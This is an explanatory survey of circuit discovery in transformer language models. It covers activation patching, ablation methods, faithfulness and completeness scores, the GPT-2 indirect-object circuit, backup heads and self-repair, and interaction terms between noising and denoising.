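# Locating circuits in transformer language models: intervening on groups of components and on single neurons

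## What is intervened on, and how a circuit is scored

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its output. Researchers take one behaviour of a language model, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and look for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. The main evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher overwrites some of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the answer changes.

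*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies mediation analysis, a method from causal inference, to language models. In the paper's analogy, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. In a language model, an internal component takes the place of the aspirin. A component can be any part of the model that a researcher can overwrite, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

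### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vectors instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

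r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention block contains several parallel heads. A head computes how much weight to put on each position up to the current one, combines information from those positions accordingly, and adds the result to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can overwrite one head's output without changing the others.

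The MLP block works on each position separately. For GPT-2, OpenAI's model family from 2019, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give its output as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the normalised vector from the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, W_in expands its 768 numbers to 3,072, the function σ transforms each one separately, and W_out (the down projection) maps them back to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers between the two matrices. Its input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the stream. Newer models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden number is a product of two terms, but the same definition applies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the input to the down projection.

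Where a neuron is measured matters because σ acts on each hidden coordinate separately. This gives the individual coordinates a special status, which Arora and colleagues call a privileged basis. The block's output has no such basis. Some studies use "neuron" more loosely. For Vig and colleagues, a neuron is a coordinate of a layer's hidden representation. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 neurons per layer for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the width of the residual stream. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) also includes coordinates from attention and from the MLP's output. Other researchers replace neurons with SAE features, which are directions in activation space learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder.

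Under the definition above, the number of neurons is the number of layers times the hidden width of the MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), 3,072 MLP neurons. That makes 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 neurons. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a hidden width of 14,336, which makes 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Overwriting each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs per sentence, and overwriting every pair of heads takes 10,296, which is still feasible. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, which is too many to try. Studies at the neuron level therefore tend to start from attribution, which uses gradients to estimate, with little compute, what overwriting each neuron would do.

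### The size of the unit, and one at a time or together

Choosing between groups and single neurons involves two decisions: how large each unit is, and whether to overwrite units one at a time or together. An attention head is already a group of coordinates (64 in GPT-2 small), so overwriting a single head changes more numbers than overwriting 12 neurons together.

Vig and colleagues used all four combinations to look for the source of gender bias in GPT-2. For example, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that". They intervened on each head alone and then on sets of heads, and found that 10 heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. They also intervened on each neuron (in their sense of the word) alone and then on growing sets, adding 96 at a time, and again found that a tiny fraction matched the effect of intervening on all of them.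 Yavuz did the same with actual MLP neurons, first one at a time and then in sets of up to 12.

Researchers usually intervene on single components and on groups of components at different stages of a project. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, describes an exploratory stage, in which researchers sweep over components one at a time to form a hypothesis, and a confirmatory stage, in which they overwrite many components at once to check it. A hypothesis from the first stage can fail in the second because components interact, so their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

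### One patching run, step by step

Patching means replacing a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. The standard test case is indirect-object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. At a logit difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

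The experiment also needs a corrupted sentence, with the same number of tokens and a different answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap the second mention of the subject for the other name: "Mary and John went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to". Now "John" is right. The logit difference is still "Mary" minus "John", so it turns negative. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A noising run for one attention head goes as follows:

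1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the head's output at every token position.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logit difference, 3.5.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but replace the head's output with the saved values. All later layers compute their results from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference. If it is 2.1, the patch has cost 1.4.
5. Repeat for the other 143 heads.

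Denoising reverses the roles. The researcher saves the head's output on the clean sentence, inserts it into a run on the corrupted sentence, and measures how much of the right answer comes back. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a common scale:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the patch lifts the logit difference from −3.5 to −1.4, the restored share is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. A share of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means full recovery. The formula works for units of any size. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, applies it to the whole hidden state at each layer and token position.

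In these invented numbers, the same head accounts for 0.2 of the gap under noising (1.4 / 7) and 0.3 under denoising. The two normally disagree because noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If a later component needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If the later component needs only A or B, noising just one does not break the behaviour, but denoising either one restores it. Denoising also favours late components, because their clean activations already contain the results of earlier clean steps. Restoring a late component can therefore bring the behaviour back without showing where those results came from. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple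 Mediators*, describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance.

The choice of corrupted sentence limits what a patch can find. Both example sentences call for a name as the next word, so a component that only raises the scores of all names has much the same activation in both, and patching it changes little. Changing all the names, as in "Alice and Bob ... Charlie", exposes more relevant components but gives less information about what each one does. Another method of corruption adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, restoring windows of neighbouring MLP layers together. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with random noise, but that peak was hardly visible with swapped words. They suspect that the noise breaks the mechanism under study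 by giving the layers inputs unlike those in normal use, and they recommend swapping words.

Both guides also recommend logit difference over probability as the measure. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a roughly linear function of the stream, so the components' contributions roughly add up. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference also ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally. However, it can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell, so a patch that simply damages the model may look like a partial recovery in a denoising run. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

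### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a component's information. There are three common ways of doing it, which differ in the value that the researcher writes in.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's value with 0. It needs no second input, but 0 has no special meaning for most components, and later parts of the model may depend on a component's usual average as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used *mean ablation* instead, which replaces the value with the component's average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names. The average keeps information that these sentences share, such as that a head is passing on a name, but removes information that varies, such as which name it is. *Resampling ablation* uses the component's value from a different input,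 and noising is a form of it in which that input is carefully chosen.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the right option by 27%, but replacing them with their mean, or with their values from other capital questions, changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about the particular city. Comparison with 12 random neurons, the usual control, did not reveal this because zeroing the random neurons had hardly any effect.

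That is a strong reason not to rely on zero ablation alone, though some recent work still does, including *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Haider and colleagues object to mean ablation too. They argue that both zeros and averages can put the model in a state it does not normally reach, and that an automated search may then find a circuit that compensates for the damage instead of the one the model ordinarily uses. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the type of ablation may change which circuit a method recovers from the same model on the same task.

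### Faithfulness and completeness

Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches a later one. To "run the circuit alone", researchers run the whole model and ablate everything outside the circuit. They then compare the result with the intact model. Arora and colleagues use two ratios for this, which they take from earlier work. Write m for the average logit difference (or another measure), M for the full model, C for the circuit, M∖C for the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated:

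faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, ablating everything brings it to 0, and the circuit alone reaches 3.2. Faithfulness is then 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The baseline is not always 0, and if ablating everything left a difference of 1.0, the same circuit would score (3.2 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or about 0.73.

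**The best completeness score is 0, not 1**, because the ratio measures how much of the behaviour remains after the circuit is ablated. If ablating the circuit in the example leaves a logit difference of 0.4, completeness is 0.1, so 90% of the behaviour depended on the circuit. That 90% is the circuit's necessity, or 1 minus the completeness score. If 2.8 were left, completeness would be 0.7, and the model could still do most of the task without the circuit. Either the researchers missed a second route, or other components took over after the ablation, which is called self-repair.

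Neither ratio means much without the size of the circuit, because the entire model, taken as its own circuit, has perfect scores of 1 and 0. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. In the example, a circuit that reached 4.4 would have a faithfulness of 1.1, which is a departure from the model's real behaviour, not an improvement.

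Older and newer papers also use the same words for different quantities. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a difference, |m(M) − m(C)|, so smaller is better. Their circuit's score differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a difference, with 0 as the perfect score. Wang and colleagues' test for completeness is harder than the ratio, because it requires the circuit and the full model to stay close after the removal of any subset K of the circuit's components. The ratio covers only the case in which K is the whole circuit.

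### How researchers form groups

The formulas apply to any set of components, however it was chosen. The architecture defines some sets, such as a head or an MLP block, and a person or an algorithm selects others. Haider and colleagues train a mask, a set of adjustable switches that control which units keep their clean activation. Shilov and colleagues describe a learned set from Feucht and colleagues, who trained a procedure to find the directions that matter for arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues then picked the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B whose output weights aligned with those directions. The table lists the main rules.

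| Grouping rule | What goes into the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By architecture | Coordinates that the model's design bundles together | Zhang and Nanda patch one whole attention head at a time |
| By functional role | Heads that do the same job | Wang and colleagues ablate all the heads that copy the right name to the output |
| By top attribution score | Units with the largest estimated effects | Arora and colleagues keep about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement |
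| By learned mask or learned set | Units that a training procedure picks out | Haider and colleagues train masks over blocks, heads and neurons |
| By co-occurrence across prompts | Neurons that often have high attribution scores on the same prompts | Shilov and colleagues link neurons across ten million prompts |

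## Experiments on groups chosen by hand

The early group experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, differ mainly in how the researchers chose the group. Some researchers ranked components by their individual effects and chose the highest-ranked ones. Others chose neighbouring layers, or heads that seemed to have the same function.

### Sets ranked by single effects

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias in GPT-2 as a ratio of probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Their effect size is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, or about 92.6 here. To test a neuron (in their looser sense), they patched its value from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence. Across sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions, changing the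 word itself had an average effect of 112.3 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared a continuation that suits the nurse ("was caring") with one that suits the farmer ("was screaming"). They changed "she" to "he" and patched only each head's attention weights.

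The experiments used two rules to form groups. The top-k rule takes the k components with the largest single effects. The greedy rule adds one component at a time, always the one that most increases the group's joint effect. The experiments applied both rules to heads but only top-k to neurons, because a greedy search over neurons needed too much computation. The 10 heads that matched the effect of all 144 were mostly in the middle layers, and the first six added by the greedy rule were all in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons, and 57% of that group were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

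A small set of components that matches the full effect may not be the whole mechanism. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect when Vig and colleagues added them, so the small sets matched the full effect partly because they left out components that reduce it.

The effects of heads and neurons also combined differently. For heads, the sum of the single effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the single effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. The measure could produce much of this gap, because a ratio of probabilities grows exponentially with the logit difference. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5% independently, their single effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be about 130. Vaidyanathan,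 Arbour and colleagues explain the close agreement for heads by arguing that changing one pronoun alters the activations so little that any interactions would be small.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to subject–verb agreement. They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse and measured how much each neuron (in the same looser sense) shifted the model's preference between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence structures with 300 prompts each.

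Finlayson and colleagues found two patterns across the layers of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. When the verb came directly after the subject, the neurons' effects grew towards the top of the model. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They took this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words. XLNet, which is trained to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, showed only the second pattern.

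They also compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer across structures. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, structures that linguists would call similar shared the most of these neurons. They chose that layer because it best fitted the expected similarities, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be for a layer fixed in advance.

Finlayson and colleagues reported the top 5% of neurons as a group, but they overwrote each neuron separately and suggested group interventions as future work. Their results show which neurons had an effect individually, but not whether those neurons are jointly responsible for the agreement. They also tried attention heads and got no consistent result. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes the sharing of heads between constructions as largely unexplored.

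### Windows of neighbouring layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used groups because single components had shown almost no effect. They studied 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (48 layers) completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then applied denoising, which they call causal tracing, and measured how many percentage points of that probability it recovered.

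Restoring the whole residual stream at one layer and one token, including everything that earlier layers had added there, worked well. The best position before the end of the prompt was the last token of the subject at layer 15, where restoring the stream recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues inferred that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at once, from four layers before the centre to five after it. Restoring MLP blocks this way at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak centred on layer 17. Attention blocks at the same token recovered only 1.6 points, though they mattered more at the last word of the prompt.

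The window makes the effect large enough to measure but makes its location less precise. A peak at layer 17 means that layers 13 to 22 together recover the most, but it doesn't show which of them matter. The peak also depends on using random noise, as Zhang and Nanda found when they swapped words instead.

A second experiment by Meng and colleagues also supports the role of the MLPs. They restored the clean stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this contrast between lower and higher layers. The early layers therefore seem to influence the answer through the MLPs above them.

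Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. To test this, they developed ROME, an editing method that changes the down projection of a single MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. The edits worked, and they took this as evidence for their account of where the facts are located.

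*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, as they should if the fact is stored there. It compared tracing effect with edit success for each of 652 facts in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), using a window of five layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in the usual layers succeeded. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

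Those last two figures make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But when they repeated the test with other editing methods, whose success varied more, and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. That maximum came from an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

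Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information while it processes a sentence, whereas editing finds where a change can override that information. An edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers have built up. Hase and colleagues do not reject the tracing results, and they credit the method with revealing the importance of the last subject token, but they object to treating a successful edit as proof that the researcher has found the right component. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models.

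### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues grouped attention heads by function rather than by position, the way a window groups layers. They proposed that the heads of GPT-2 small solve the indirect-object task in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

They worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Ordinary patching of a head includes every later consequence of the change. Path patching isolates the effect of one head on a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the input to a later head:

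1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the head under test set to its value from the random-name version and all other heads held at their original values. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the value that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, insert only that saved value at the receiver, and measure the logit difference.

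Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found the heads that write the answer. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued back towards the input. At each stage they also examined which positions each head attended to and what it wrote. They found a circuit of 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

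| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
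| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name that they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the heads' functions varies in strength, and is good for the name movers. In a test of whether a head would copy whatever name it attended to, all three succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about the duplicate token and induction heads, for which they say they skipped some checks for lack of time.

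They patched all four S-inhibition heads together, using sentences that separated two signals the heads might send, which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The position signal therefore matters more than the name signal.

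### How the backup heads came to light

Several heads in each class do similar work, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some. To check, they ablated all three name movers at once. These heads write the answer, so ablating them should have greatly reduced the logit difference, but it fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated and found that the model had recovered in two ways. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main source of the right answer. The two negative name movers also worked less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 even began to support it.

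Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest new heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% "backup name movers", and they describe this cut-off as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the repeated name and writes against it.

Finding the backups' role required ablating all three name movers together and then running a second search on the damaged model. Path patching on the intact model could not have revealed that role, because it holds all other heads fixed while it tests one. Ablating the name movers one at a time would not have isolated it either, because the other two remain in place.

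The MLP blocks are a simpler example of an effect that only a group intervention reveals. The model could still do the task after ablating any single MLP except the first, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Someone who tested them only one at a time might have concluded that the later MLPs do not matter. Wang and colleagues left all MLPs intact in their circuit, so their account covers only the attention heads.

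### Testing the circuit as a whole

The circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues showed that this figure is of little use by itself. They built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26, so it would rank as the better circuit on faithfulness alone.

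Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness criterion separated the two circuits under two of the three methods they used to choose which heads to remove. When they removed random sets, or whole classes such as the name movers, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the 13-head circuit did not. When they used a greedy search for the sets that would cause the largest mismatch, they found similarly large gaps for both circuits, of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

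One of the sets from the greedy search contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Most of the other sets also mix classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. The circuit thus passed when the researchers removed groups they had defined themselves, but failed when they removed groups that mixed classes. In those cases, the full model can still do much of the task in some way that the 26 heads do not account for.

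The third criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit is needed. Removing one head often changes little while similar heads remain, so researchers can remove other heads first. For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads are removed, removing 8.10 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The standard is lenient, because each head needs only one set of other heads whose removal reveals its effect, and Wang and colleagues looked for that set case by case. Two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41 after all the name movers and negative name movers were removed.

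The circuit helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in GPT-2 small. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added another mention of the name that was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit.

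### Self-repair between whole layers

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

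They studied factual recall, treating a whole layer of attention heads or a whole MLP block as the unit. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated by passing that output straight through the final matrix. The total effect is how much that logit changes under resampling ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts. Ablation removes the direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller in most layers and on most prompts.

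To see why, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effect of every later one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP blocks lower the score of the top answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This resembles what happened in GPT-2 small, where the backups did more and the negative name movers did less.

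The compensation was only partial, so ablation still lowered the answer's logit on average. McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples largely anecdotal, and went on to analyse all layers across the full dataset. They also note that experiments that ablate one layer at a time cannot show whether layer 20 replaces only the missing contribution to the logit or also supplies information that later layers need. Distinguishing these would require ablating several layers together.

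### How much depended on a prior guess

McGrath and colleagues could detect self-repair without knowing what any layer does, because they tested every layer and compared two measurements. But a layer contains many heads, and the method does not identify which of them compensate.

Wang and colleagues identified the heads only because they already had a theory. They knew which three heads to ablate together because they had worked out that all three copy names. Without that knowledge, they would have had to choose among 487,344 possible sets of three heads in GPT-2 small. Even a search through all of them for large effects would probably have missed the name movers, since ablating them caused a drop of only 5%. The small drop was informative because the theory predicted a large one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues similarly criticize the search for backups for depending on prior hypotheses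 about the heads' functions, an approach they say does not scale.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measure the problem in *Slaying the Hydra*. With standard noising, the backup name movers score 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. The backups' score also means that they are active in the intact model, despite their name. When the researchers hold some of the later components at their original values, so that these cannot compensate, the primary name movers score higher, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups. The researchers average over many random choices of which components to hold fixed, so the method does not require knowing the backups in advance.

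## Why a group's effect is not the sum of its members' effects

In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, while the later MLP blocks had little effect individually but a large effect together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues give a theory that covers such cases. They show that the effect measured in an ordinary noising experiment on one component includes an interaction between that component and the rest of the model, and that an experiment on a group adds interactions among its members.

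### Two effects and the term between them

Write a for the clean sentence and a′ for the corrupted one. Y(a) is the model's output on the clean sentence, here the logit difference, and M(a) is the value that a component M takes on it. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean sentence when a researcher overwrites M with its corrupted value. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

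NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Take the invented head from the patching example earlier. Its four logit differences cover every combination of the head and its surroundings:

| | Head clean | Head corrupted | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean sentence | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 (NIE) |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted sentence | −1.4 | −3.5 | 2.1 (PIE) |

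The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two effects, 1.4 − 2.1 = −0.7. In general:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

NIE = PIE + INT

A negative interaction means the head has less effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean sentence. If the head's effect did not depend on what the rest of the model was processing, the interaction would be 0, and noising and denoising would measure the same effect.

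The names of these effects vary between papers. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains that a "pure" effect excludes interaction. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that term for the quantity that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call pure. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), Vig and colleagues' "natural" effect is also the pure one.

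### Every component has a bypass

The interaction arises because the residual stream carries information around every component. For an attention head, this bypass is the stream as it entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP block, it is the same stream that the block reads. Overwriting a component changes what it adds to the stream but does not change the bypass.

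Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and the bypass, and they process it with nonlinear functions. Normalisation, for example, divides the stream by a measure of its size, so the same head output has less effect when the bypass is large. The final logit difference therefore depends on the component and the bypass jointly, and part of the change cannot be attributed to either alone.

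Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also derive how large the interaction can be:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference in the component's output between the two sentences, δ_B is the same difference for the bypass, and H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives that measures the curvature of the rest of the computation between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both sentences. It is also zero if the rest of the computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over that range, because an affine function has no curvature.

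### When the interaction is small

Similar sentences make both differences small, so noising and denoising should rank components alike. To test this, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each measure and correlated the two rankings. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and should prefer endings above 32.

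| Task | Rank correlation between NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The disagreement was worse in some larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the indirect-object task with three unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. Noising and denoising would thus give a researcher almost unrelated lists of important heads in GPT-2 medium.

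Using very similar sentences is a poor remedy because it also hides components. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, one name still occurs twice, so noising the heads that detect repetition has little effect. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26. When the corrupted sentence uses three unrelated names instead, induction head 5.5 ranks second of all 144 heads.

Interactions are also rare in transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into a transformer. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the same operation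 seldom reads both a component's output and the signal that bypasses it. A method that finds the right circuit in these models may still fail in a trained model, where interactions are common.

### The heads that change rank

In the indirect-object circuit, the two measures can differ widely for a single head. These averages come from 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the corrupted sentence in each pair has three unrelated names. Rank 1 is the most helpful of the 144 heads.

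| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but its interaction cancels almost 90% of that effect. Head 9.6's interaction more than cancels its pure effect. Noising therefore suggests that head 9.6 harms the answer, although inserting its clean output into the corrupted run helps more than inserting the clean output of any other head except 9.9.

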